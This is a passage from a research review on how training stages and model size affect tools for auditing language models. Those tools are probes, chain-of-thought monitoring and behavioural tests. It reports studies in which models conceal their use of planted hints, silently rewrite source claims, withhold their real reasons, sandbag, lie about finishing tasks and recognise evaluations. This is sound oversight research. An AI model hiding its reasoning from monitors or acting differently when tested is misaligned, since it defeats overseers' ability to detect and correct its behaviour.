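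*Telling FIBS*, unlike Kumar, found one type of probe less reliable on the smallest models. In its answer-key test, the probe caught 53% to 97% of lies in Qwen3.5 models from 9B upwards, with false alarms on at most 7% of honest replies. The false-alarm rate was at least 20% on the 2B model, and was also high on the smallest Nemotron-3 model. These probes were tested on a single fixed question, whereas Kumar's were tested under a change of style, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together, though, they don't support a general rule that probes get worse as models grow.

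### What is known for each tool

| Tool | Effect of the training recipe | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the prompt | Small: AUC changes of −0.011 to +0.010 after distillation | No clear trend from 7B to 32B |
| Probe on the answer | Large drop when thinking is on, mostly recovered by refitting; transfer between instruct and reasoning siblings untested | Depends on layer and training data |
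| Sparse autoencoder | Usually transfers from base to instruct, with exceptions; transfer to reasoning models untested | Untested |
| Activation oracle | Survives small fine-tuning of its own model; transfer to a reasoning sibling untested | Untested |
| Jacobian lens | Weak on one organism, with no non-reasoning sibling | Untested |

"Untested" here refers to these studies, and each gap needs only released models and ordinary computing resources to fill.

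Only the first row has data for both sizes and both recipes. The 14B and 32B Qwen models are the cleanest pair for comparing sizes. At 14B, the reused probe scored 0.023 lower on the distilled model than on the instruct model, and at 32B it scored 0.004 higher. The 0.027 difference between these changes is within the uncertainty of the measurements, so it doesn't establish that distillation harms the probe less in the larger model, which would be the opposite of what auditors worry about. The two sizes also differed in precision, because Tsatsos loaded the 32B models in a compressed 4-bit form and the others at 16 bits.

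None of these figures is an audit success rate. A probe with an AUC of 0.90 can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but someone had to decide to look for harmful requests. On AuditBench, the agent wasn't told what to look for, and it sometimes missed the behaviour even when it had the right features. A tool could stay just as accurate after reasoning training but help less, because the agent may have to find the relevant activation in a trace of several thousand tokens.

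## Does reading the chain of thought reveal more or less after each stage of training?

A reasoning trace can give an auditor a written account of why a model answered as it did. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Auditors did much better on medical model organisms that openly cited their bias, so if a training stage makes traces less open, audits will fail more often even if the model's size and the strength of its behaviour stay the same.

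The closest evidence comes from three 2026 studies that tested released checkpoints one training stage at a time. Each measured how much a model's own text reveals, but none included an audit.

### Following a hint and concealing it

The usual test of openness is to plant a hint and see whether the trace credits it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, put a wrong answer into a block of metadata attached to a multiple-choice question, next to labels such as "peer-reviewed". They report two rates:

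- Follow rate = answers that match the hint ÷ all answers
- Concealment rate = matching answers whose trace doesn't credit the hint ÷ all matching answers

"Concealment" describes only the text. A trace can leave out the hint without any intention to hide it.

The follow rate and the concealment rate have to be reported separately because they affect an auditor differently. Suppose one model follows the hint in 40 of 200 answers and credits it in 30 of those. Its follow rate is 20% and its concealment rate is 25%. Another model follows the hint in 10 of 200 answers and credits it in 2, which gives rates of 5% and 80%. Counting only the answers where a model followed the hint without crediting it would make the two look alike, with 10 for the first and 8 for the second. But an auditor who read all the traces would find 30 that credit the hint from the first model and only 2 from the second.

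Across eleven models, Dhoot and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often a model followed hints and how often it concealed doing so. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often, but its concealment rate was in the middle of the range. GPT-5.5 had the highest concealment rate, though it followed hints only moderately often.

Concealment also depends on how much work the hint requires. In some tests the model had to calculate the planted answer, for example by adding numbers that stood for letters. Concealed following then fell close to the rate expected by chance for most models, because a model that needs the trace to do the calculation leaves it there. Many behaviours that auditors look for, such as flattery, need no calculation, so a model can engage in them without revealing them in the trace. Models tended to write out their use of a hint even when they could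 have worked out the answer silently, but training that penalises this might stop it.

### Olmo 3 Think after each stage

Dhoot and colleagues gave the simple hint to four checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B Think: the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. They drew questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and kept those that all four checkpoints answered correctly at least half the time, so that a model wouldn't follow the hint merely because it couldn't answer the question. They then took the 100 hardest of these and sampled 20 answers to each from every checkpoint.

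| Checkpoint | Follow rate | Concealment rate | Open following, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 11% | 78% | Unreliable |
| After SFT | 19% | 43% | About 11% |
| After DPO | 15% | 57% | About 6% |
| After RLVR | 10% | 51% | About 5% |

The last column is the follow rate multiplied by the share of hint-following cases in which the model credits the hint. It is approximate because the published concealment rates correct for how often the model would choose the hinted option anyway.

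The apparent fall in concealment, from 78% in the base model to 43% after SFT, doesn't show that SFT made the model more open. The base model has no chat format, so Dhoot and colleagues gave it a page of worked solutions to continue. Sometimes it copied the planted letter without any reasoning, and sometimes it gave the answer first and filled in the reasoning afterwards. At other times it rambled for tens of thousands of characters and ended with a guess. A judge model marked such traces as concealing the hint, but they are weak evidence of how open the model was.

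After SFT, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed that the hint in the metadata gave a different one, and wrote that it would follow the hint. After DPO, it followed the hint less often, but when it did, it tended to look for a new derivation of the planted answer and present it as its own insight. The change in concealment from DPO to RLVR was not statistically significant, so RLVR did not restore the openness seen after SFT.

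The traces after DPO are a problem for any method that checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) scores traces on legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning a person needs to reach the same output). A clear derivation of the wrong answer could score well on both without mentioning where the answer came from.

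How much harder auditing becomes after each stage depends on whether the models follow the hint equally often. If each trace has the chance of open following shown in the table, an auditor who reads 20 traces has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one admission after SFT, 74% after DPO and 63% after RLVR. The drop from DPO to RLVR comes entirely from the model following the hint less often. If researchers equalised the strength of the planted behaviour across a matched family, only the concealment rate would matter, and the RLVR model would be no harder to catch than the DPO model.

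The result also depends on how strict the judge is. Among traces counted as concealing, the share that mentioned the metadata without crediting it for the answer rose from 48% after SFT to 57% after DPO and 76% after RLVR. By a rough calculation, when the model followed the planted answer, its trace didn't mention the metadata at all in 22% of cases after SFT, 25% after DPO and 12% after RLVR. An auditor who treats any mention of odd metadata as a lead might therefore do best on the final model. In its traces after RLVR, the model often relied on a "success rate" listed in the metadata instead of the planted answer itself, which a careful reader would still find suspicious.

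Writing a trace usually made the model less likely to follow the hint. After SFT, the hint changed 30% of answers when the model had to respond immediately and 19% when it could reason first. After RLVR, the figures were 19% and 7%. Reasoning did not reduce the hint's effect after DPO (9% without a trace and 11% with one), which fits the impression that the DPO model used its reasoning to justify the hint. These results come from one model family and one kind of hint. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answers in Olmo's DPO data, so the Olmo model may have picked up Qwen's style of argument.

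### Do explanations become more informative?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured something quite different. They gave a model a short profile, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction with an explanation. Another model then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation gives the real criteria, it should improve the prediction. Their score is the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

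NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen3 32B, explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictor models from 71.2% to 81.4%. They added 10.3 points before rounding, out of a possible 28.8, so the NSG is 35.6%.

In Olmo 3, NSG rose through post-training at both 7B and 32B, in both the Think and Instruct branches. The 32B Think branch reached its highest score, 34.3%, after the extended reinforcement learning that produced Olmo 3.1 Think. The clear exception was at the start of the Instruct branch, where training the shared SFT checkpoint on examples without reasoning traces lowered its NSG.

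By this measure, explanations were most useful after the full reasoning recipe. But a higher NSG doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows or reports more about itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the three largest Qwen3 models, the borrowed explanations scored 31.2% and the models' own scored 34.2%. Most of the gain therefore comes from information that any sensible explanation would contain, and later training could raise the score by making a model's explanations clearer or its decisions more conventional.

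These explanations are also short answers written for a user, not reasoning traces. When Mayne and colleagues gave the predictors Qwen3's raw traces instead, NSG was lower. The traces averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations, so the useful part may have been harder to find. An auditor who wants to know a model's ordinary criteria might do better to ask for an explanation than to read the trace.

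That advice fails when the influence is something the model tends not to report. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a line into the reasoning of three models telling them to leave an obvious name off a list, such as Einstein from the greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then asked the models why the name was missing. When the inserted line gave hatred of humans as the reason, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it in 5.1% of its replies and usually gave some harmless reason instead. The real cause was visible in the trace, but an auditor who relied only on the interview would miss it.

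### Silent changes to a source

The third study concerns whether a model reports what a document says. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of institutional reports. The two documents in a pair were identical except that one made a claim the model would agree with and the other made a claim it would reject. The model had to summarise each. A summary counted as faithful if it kept the claim intact, even if a separate disclaimer disagreed with it. The score is:

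FaithGap = faithful summaries of agreeable documents (%) − faithful summaries of disagreeable documents (%)

A gap of zero means the model's own opinion makes no difference. Zahraei and colleagues tracked the gap through the Instruct branch of Olmo 3 and through Tulu 3, an earlier family of instruct models from the Allen Institute for AI. They did not test Olmo 3 Think.

| Model | Gap after SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Increase at DPO | Increase at DPO when told to reason first |
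|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 | 19.8 | 2.5 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 27.0 | 10.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 | 12.4 | 8.6 |

The gap grew at DPO in all four models, and RLVR never brought it back to the SFT level. If the base models had no gap, DPO would also have widened it more than any other stage in every model, though in Olmo 3 32B the difference would be slight, with DPO adding 12.4 percentage points and SFT 12.3.

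DPO also made the changes harder to notice in some models. On safety-related topics, Tulu 3 70B reversed the document's claim without any signal to the reader in 6.2% of summaries after SFT and 46.9% after DPO. Visible hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

The last column is relevant to reasoning models because it shows the results when the instructions told the model to think before summarising. The SFT versions already had larger gaps in this condition, and DPO increased them less. For Tulu 3 8B, DPO barely increased the gap. DPO could therefore affect a model that always writes a trace quite differently from one that answers directly.

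The written reasoning revealed more in some models than in others. GPT-4o's most common unfaithful reasoning covered the structure of the summary and never the truth of the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically argued that the source was misinformation and then declined to report it. Zahraei and colleagues regard Claude's pattern as dangerous because it looks responsible to a monitor. But Claude's reasoning is much more useful than GPT-4o's to an auditor checking whether the model rewrites sources, because it includes the motive.

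#### Removing the safety data

To test whether safety training causes the gap, Zahraei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Tulu 3 data with and without the examples a classifier had marked as safety-related.

| Documents | After SFT, all data | After SFT, safety data removed | After DPO, all data | After DPO, safety data removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety topics | 17.1 | 14.9 | 40.4 | 32.9 |
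| Facts and mathematics | 10.0 | 10.3 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| All | 9.7 | 8.7 | 21.8 | 20.2 |

Zahraei and colleagues found that removing the safety training data cut the final gap on safety topics by 7.5 points but left more than four fifths of it in place, and the gap on factual topics grew. The removal was substantial, since it lowered the model's score on safety tests from 80.1 to 48.4. Most of the gap on safety topics must therefore come from other post-training data or methods, or from what the model learned before post-training. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that safety training is a primary driver of the problem on those topics.

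In another experiment, Zahraei and colleagues reran the DPO stage of Tulu 3 8B on 1,119 pairs in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of a disagreeable document. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. So DPO doesn't have to make a model less faithful, and its usual effect probably depends on which answers developers mark as better.

### Where the three studies agree

| Study | Checkpoints | Text examined | Change at DPO | Change at RLVR |
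|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhoot and colleagues | Olmo 3 Think, 32B | Reasoning trace | More concealment | No significant change in concealment |
| Mayne and colleagues | Olmo 3 Think and Instruct, 7B and 32B | Explanation for the user | Part of a general rise in NSG | Highest NSG of the 32B Think branch |
| Zahraei and colleagues | Tulu 3, 8B and 70B; Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B and 32B | Summary of a document | Larger gap in all four | Small and mixed |

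All three papers found that a model's text can become more or less revealing during post-training, even though the model's size stays fixed. Two found that DPO makes the text less revealing, and neither found that RLVR reverses this. The overall rise in NSG, however, suggests that the text becomes more revealing.

These results can all be true. NSG tests ordinary criteria, such as a patient's age, that a model has no obvious reason to leave out. Preference tuning could teach a model to explain those criteria well and also to present an answer taken from a hint as its own. Auditors mostly look for behaviours that a model does not report, so the hint test is probably the closest of the three to their problem. However, a hint in the prompt is very different from a behaviour trained into the weights.

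### Why a plain comparison would blame the wrong stage

A researcher who compares a DeepSeek-R1 distillation with its instruct sibling may mistake an effect of preference tuning for an effect of reasoning traces. The distillation had only SFT, while an instruct model has usually had preference tuning as well. If preference tuning makes models less open, the distillation will look more open for that reason.

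Tulu 3 shows how large this mistake could be. The 8B model's FaithGap was 6.3 points after SFT and 23.2 at the end of training. If the first checkpoint were treated as a distilled reasoning model and the second as an instruct model, the comparison would show a 17-point benefit from "reasoning training", even though neither is a reasoning model.

Researchers could also make the opposite error by comparing the final Olmo 3 Think, which had DPO, with a model that had only SFT. They would then blame reasoning training for any concealment that DPO introduced. They can avoid much of this error by comparing Olmo 3's Think and Instruct branches after the same stage (SFT with SFT, then DPO with DPO), although the two branches used different preference data. A cleaner experiment would apply one set of preference pairs to both SFT checkpoints, then plant the same behaviour in those checkpoints and the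 two resulting DPO models and audit all four. If the audit success rate fell equally after DPO in both branches, preference tuning would be the likely cause.

### Is the effect larger in larger models?

NSG rose through Olmo 3's post-training at both 7B and 32B. The FaithGap also grew during DPO at every size tested, but by more points in the larger models. In Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO added 6.3 points at 7B and 12.4 at 32B. As a multiple of the SFT gap, the effect was about the same at both sizes (2.3 times and 2.0 times), because the larger model already had a larger gap. In Tulu 3, DPO had a larger effect at 70B than at 8B by both measures. By the end of training, the larger model had the larger gap in both families, by 9.4 points in Olmo 3 and 8.2 in Tulu 3.

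Explanations don't get worse with size. Among Qwen3 models, NSG rose steadily from 11.0% at 0.6B to 35.6% at 32B. Among Gemma 3 models, it rose from 17.5% at 1B to 36.5% at 4B and then levelled off. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very small models explain themselves badly and that size matters little beyond a modest level of ability. The hint test on Olmo 3 checkpoints covered only the 32B model, so it can't show whether DPO increases concealment in a 7B model.

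Hao and colleagues report a suggestive difference between two Qwen3 models. Given the misanthropic reason, the 8B and 235B models both left the name out of about 92% of answers. When asked why, the 8B model disclosed the reason in 1.0% of replies and the 235B model in 17.9%. With a milder reason, such as Einstein's name having become political propaganda, the disclosure rates were 14.2% and 70.9%. The larger model disclosed its reason far more often at almost the same follow rate, but it was trained with the full flagship recipe while the 8B model was distilled, so the difference can't be attributed to size.

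### Frontier models

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) has the best evidence on large commercial models. It defines monitorability as how well a second model, the monitor, can predict some property of a model's behaviour from the text it is shown. The full paper, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, covers 24 test environments that include sabotage, cheating on impossible coding tasks and bias from a user's stored details. The score is:

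g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of real cases and clears 95% of the others scores 0.855, while random guessing scores 0.25. Unlike the concealment rate, this score penalises false alarms, which also matter to an auditor.

When a prompt includes a hint, the researchers can't tell which individual answers the hint caused, so they calculate the minimum share. If a model picks an option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with a hint toward it, the hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the answers that match the hint. A monitor that flags at least 71% of the matching answers receives the full detection score.

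**Reinforcement learning.** OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its frontier training runs and found that it rose in the early steps, then stayed fairly level. This agrees with the Olmo 3 result that RLVR had little effect on concealment, but it comes from only two runs, and OpenAI says that much larger ones could still reduce monitorability.

Models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor, and a monitor that saw only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved slightly with more reasoning effort in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and not at all in GPT-5.2. The obvious difference is that extra effort gives a monitor more chain of thought to read, while the explanation stays short. An auditor who can set the effort level should therefore probably set it high and read the chain of thought.

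OpenAI trained a series of models on the same reinforcement learning tasks after pretraining them with amounts of compute that spanned a hundredfold range. It then varied their reasoning effort to compare them at equal ability. A smaller model that thought for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that thought briefly. OpenAI calls the extra compute needed to use the smaller model a "monitorability tax". One explanation is that a larger model does more computation per token and so can leave more of its reasoning unwritten.

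This is a much better test of the effect of size than any comparison of released models, because the later training data were the same for every model. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend. The result also concerns models matched for ability, so an audit of a large model at high effort could still reveal more than an audit of a small one at low effort.

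Monitorability was well below the averages on some tests. It was very low on a test of whether models side with users in moral disputes, and flattery and deference are among the behaviours auditors most often plant. Guan and colleagues also found real misses where a model lied about finishing a task with broken tools. They suggest that such a lie is too simple to need reasoning, which matches what Dhoot and colleagues found with simple hints.

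Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it did "something sketchy", helped the monitor, especially when the original reasoning was short. Most of the benefit came from the model's chain of thought in response to the question, and the answers alone helped less. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 rarely disclosed the inserted reason when Hao and colleagues asked them directly. Auditors who interview a reasoning model should save the chain of thought for every reply.

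In an April 2026 follow-up, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), OpenAI released most of the test data and promised to report monitorability in the safety documents for future frontier reasoning models, for as long as it remains an important part of the company's safety strategy. OpenAI also corrected a misleading result from one reinforcement learning run, in which monitorability on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) had seemed to fall late in training, as if the model had learned to hide its sandbagging.

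The model had largely stopped sandbagging. The earlier method sampled 30 answers to each question with an incentive to do badly and 30 without, then kept every question where the incentive seemed to have an effect. When the incentive has no real effect, about half the questions pass that test by chance, and the monitor's score drops because it fails to detect sandbagging that isn't there. The new method uses 60% of the samples to choose the questions and the rest to score the monitor. From about step 600, too few questions passed for the score to be meaningful.

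The same mistake could easily affect a stage-by-stage audit study. Each stage after SFT made Olmo 3 Think less likely to follow the hint, and by the end the hint changed only about 7% of answers. At rates that low, a few answers that match the hint by chance can look like concealment. Researchers who audit successive checkpoints should therefore report how many answers each concealment rate is based on.

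## Do behavioural tests give different results on reasoning models?

In a behavioural test, auditors give a model a set of prompts and score what it does. The results can be misleading for a reasoning model because it may behave differently when it reasons, or may recognise the test and change its behaviour. Auditors can handle the first problem by testing the model in the mode people use. The second is harder to fix, and the evidence conflicts on whether reasoning makes it worse.

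### Harmful answers with thinking on and off

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, tested four Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, using the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a publicly available safety test. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and replies scoring 3 or more counted as harmful.

| Qwen3 model | How it learned to reason | Harmful, thinking off | Harmful, thinking on | Increase (points) |
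|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Distillation | 15.39% | 22.94% | 7.55 |
| 8B | Distillation | 9.76% | 15.72% | 5.96 |
| 30B mixture-of-experts | Distillation | 7.41% | 14.10% | 6.69 |
| 32B | Flagship recipe, with reinforcement learning | 7.63% | 23.12% | 15.49 |

In the 4B and 32B rows, thinking raises the harmful rate by 7.55 percentage points at 4B and 15.49 at 32B. With thinking off, the 32B model gives harmful replies half as often as the 4B model, a difference of 7.76 points, but with thinking on the two rates are almost the same. An auditor who tested only with thinking off would wrongly expect the larger model to give fewer harmful replies when it reasons too. Thinking also increases the odds of a harmful reply more at 32B, by a factor of 3.6 compared with 1.6 at 4B.

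Model size may not cause that interaction. Thinking raises the harmful rate by 6 to 8 points in all three distilled models, and the rate falls from 4B to 8B in both modes. Only the 32B model shows a larger increase, and it is the only one of the four that had reinforcement learning of its own. The flagship recipe could explain the difference, although one model isn't enough to confirm this.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on smaller Qwen3 models, with different requests and a different judge. Thinking raised the share of unsafe final answers from 47.1% to 52.8% at 0.6B, from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7B, from 16.4% to 18.9% at 4B and from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8B. The increase at 8B could be due to chance. Both studies found an effect in the same direction, but its size clearly depends on the test. These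 figures also exclude harmful help in the reasoning trace. A model can write such help there and then refuse in its final answer, so auditors have to decide whether to count it.

### Why this measures a mode and not training

Both modes share weights that have already been through reasoning training, so these comparisons can't show what that training did to the model's safety.

A Qwen3 model with thinking off also differs from an ordinary instruct model. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) compared models that have a thinking switch with a pure instruct model and found that switching thinking off only partly removes long deliberation and reflective phrases. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3 4B with thinking off, some attention heads (the components that pick which earlier tokens to draw on) focus on the empty reasoning block, and that disabling those heads made refusals less likely. The empty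 block, which an instruct model doesn't have, therefore seems to help the model refuse.

Yan and colleagues tested the effect of training separately by fine-tuning eight open models on mathematics. Training on word problems with worked solutions raised the harmful rate by about 5 points on average. Training the models only to copy text from the same problems hardly changed the rate, which suggests that the reasoning caused the increase rather than the exposure to mathematics.

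The content of the reasoning mattered more than its length. The researchers edited a set of longer solutions to include lazy habits, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess. Training on these solutions raised the harmful rate in all eight models, while training on solutions of similar length without those habits lowered it in five. Two kinds of reasoning training could therefore change the result of the same behavioural test in opposite directions.

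### Safety scores across Olmo 3's training

Latif and colleagues also tested the 7B Olmo 3 checkpoints on two public sets of harmful requests. The figures are the shares of unsafe final answers:

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |

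Think has the higher unsafe rate at both stages, but Latif and colleagues warn that the two branches differ in their data and objectives, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so the fall in the unsafe rate from 8.9% to 3.0% shows the effect of further SFT without reasoning traces. It doesn't show that learning to reason made a safe model less safe.

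The RL-Zero models varied far more. On SORRY-Bench, the version trained on instruction-following gave unsafe answers 10.3% of the time, and the version trained on general tasks did so 55.7% of the time. The two models share a base model, size and training method, so an auditor who knows only that a model was trained with reinforcement learning can predict little about its score.

These starting rates also affect audits of planted behaviours. A planted willingness to help with harmful requests would stand out less against Think's 15.3% on AILuminate than against Instruct's 9.8%.

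Some behavioural results barely change with training. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how well Olmo 3 distinguishes good sources from bad ones. The model's sensitivity to fabricated statistics stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 throughout, so an auditor looking for that weakness should find it at any stage. Its sensitivity to incoherent descriptions of a method did change, rising from 0.44 after SFT to 0.61 after the longest reinforcement learning run.

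### Does longer reasoning make a model less safe?

Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, limited Qwen3 models to 0, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Their "alignment loss rate" is the share of a model's accuracy on competition mathematics that disappears when the problems are wrapped in a distracting scenario, so it doesn't measure harm. For the 14B model, this rate rose from 9.2% to 20.8% and then to 33.1% as the limit increased. Accuracy on the wrapped problems also rose with more reasoning, from 28.75% to 32.91%, but by less than accuracy on the original problems.

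Wu and colleagues also tested refusals. Qwen3 8B refused 100% of plain harmful requests with reasoning off and 99.81% with it on. When the researchers disguised the requests using known attack methods, the model refused less often with reasoning on for every method. The plain requests were too easy to show much difference between the modes. Yan and colleagues found a 6-point difference in the same model with other requests, so seeing no effect on an easy test doesn't show that there is none.

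### Where a reasoning model decides to refuse

An instruct model must either refuse or comply as it starts its answer, whereas a reasoning model could commit to one or the other at any point in its trace. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested the trace's effect on refusal by giving four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, with five traces per request and five answers per trace. Answers that followed the same trace agreed much more than answers that followed different traces, so the trace affects whether the model refuses.

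The researchers then took requests whose outcome depended strongly on the trace, and regenerated the rest of the reply from successive points in it. In the 8B Llama distillation of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For a request about identity theft, compliance averaged 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the opening presented the crime as something the model was trying to figure out, and 0.00 when it noted that someone was asking about it. The 7B Qwen distillation responded similarly to the same openings, perhaps because both models learned from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning and taught to reason about safety rules, the decision formed more gradually.

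*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that the outcome is often predictable even earlier, from the activation at the first token of the trace. Linear probes trained on that activation in four models, including Qwen3 8B and Olmo 3 7B Think, predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95.

Ri and colleagues also sampled 32 replies to each request with thinking on and 32 with it off. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where it changed, three of the models mostly moved towards compliance on both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B moved towards refusal. Thinking changed how cautious the models were overall, but did not make them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

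The two studies are compatible because the prompt largely determines the outcome for most requests, and the first study deliberately looked at borderline requests, where it doesn't. On those requests, a second answer from the same trace adds almost no information, so an auditor should sample a new trace each time. Prefilling the first sentence of a trace might also work better as an audit tool on distilled models than on models like GPT-OSS-20B, but these studies did not test this on hidden behaviours.

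### Does reasoning make a model better at recognising tests?

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, 2026) gave 37 open models 500 chat transcripts and asked them whether each one came from an evaluation or from real use. The best model reached an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Within a model family, instruction tuning raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.17. A tenfold increase in parameters raised it by only about 0.07. Switching thinking on or off in Qwen3 changed the AUC by less than 0.015 at every model size, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

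That seems to contradict Baek and colleagues, whose thinking models answered "evaluation" 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points more often than their instruct siblings. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Nayan and colleagues | Baek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One set of weights, thinking on or off | Separately trained thinking and instruct models |
| Material | Transcripts of chats | Prompts in a researcher's or an ordinary user's style |
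| Model size | 0.5B to 32B | 80B and larger |
| Score | AUC | Share of "evaluation" answers |

Both results come from asking models to classify text, and Baek and colleagues asked for the label "REAL" or "EVAL", so neither result measures a spontaneous reaction. The difference in material could still explain the difference in results, since a whole conversation contains different clues from a single prompt.

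Size doesn't explain much either, at least among the larger models. The gap was 30.8 points for the 80B Qwen3 pair and 9.3 points for the 235B pair, so it didn't grow steadily with size. But these models are all larger than those in the other study, so there could still be an effect that appears only in large models.

The choice of score explains more. A model can answer "evaluation" more often because it has become better at spotting tests or because it has become more suspicious of everything. AUC measures only the first of these. Baek and colleagues published separate rates for the two writing styles, which makes it possible to estimate an AUC for telling the styles apart:

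| Model | "Evaluation", researcher style | "Evaluation", ordinary style | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 80B Instruct | 18.3% | 5.0% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 57.5% | 27.5% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 59.2% | 20.0% | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 63.6% | 34.5% | 0.70 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 78.3% | 21.7% | 0.87 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95.8% | 60.5% | 0.85 |

The estimates use the same formula as for probes, Φ(d / √2), and assume that the model's suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for each style. On that assumption, no thinking model is clearly better than its instruct sibling at separating the styles, and the 235B one is worse. The thinking models mainly label more of every style as a test, which resolves much of the contradiction.

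General suspicion still matters in an audit. Every prompt an auditor sends is a test, so a model that suspects every prompt of being a test will be right throughout the audit. The AUC can stay flat while this suspicion becomes much more common, so researchers should also report how often the model suspects a test.

The difference between switching modes and training separate models may also contribute. At a fixed threshold, Qwen3 14B classified 65.8% of transcripts correctly with thinking on and 66.0% with it off, which gives no sign that writing a trace made it much more suspicious. If writing a trace has little effect, the training of the separate thinking models could have raised their suspicion. Researchers could test this by running the same prompts on the original Qwen3 4B in both modes and on its separate Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507 models.

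### How often models mention the test

Models can also bring up the possibility of a test without being asked. Heidari and colleagues sampled 3,000 answers to honesty-test prompts from each Olmo 3 checkpoint and counted those with any sign of evaluation awareness:

| Stage | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50% | 0.90% |
| After SFT | 3.73% | 3.37% |
| After DPO | 2.50% | 3.83% |
| Final Think model | 3.23% | 6.10% |

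After SFT, the two sizes are about equal. The final reinforcement learning stage adds 2.3 points at 32B and 0.7 at 7B. The counts are small, and the judge rated most of these remarks weak or ambiguous. Heidari and colleagues also capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, which probably cut off many traces. In Qwen3, the rate did not increase with size (5.43% at 8B and 5.27% at 32B), although those two models also had different recipes.

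*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) provides better evidence for an effect of reinforcement learning. It compares Olmo 3 Think with Olmo 3.1 Think at 32B, which differ only in the length of the RLVR stage. Verbalised evaluation awareness roughly doubled over about three more weeks of RLVR, so the longer training is the obvious cause. Bharadwaj and Kirk caution that the result may not carry over to frontier models, because their training differs a lot from Olmo's.

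### Does awareness grow with size?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim about model size in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They trained linear probes to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in 15 models, from 0.27B to 70B parameters, and report that the probes' performance rises with model size as a power law. They suggest using this trend to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models.

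The trend of awareness rising with model size is weaker than it sounds. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because of "anomalous awareness patterns", which they link to earlier reports that Qwen had seen benchmark data. The appendix shows that awareness did not rise with size in Qwen. Leaving Qwen out makes the trend look more general than it is, even if there is reason to distrust the Qwen results. Each model's score also comes from its best layer, and larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances to get a high score by luck.

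Nayan and colleagues trained similar probes and found that the relationship between model size and AUC depends on the family. Among the Gemma 3 instruct models, the best AUC rose from 0.68 at 1B to 0.76 at 4B and 0.81 at 12B. Among Qwen3 models with thinking off, it was 0.72 at 0.6B and 0.68 at 14B. A 1B Llama model had the highest AUC, 0.86.

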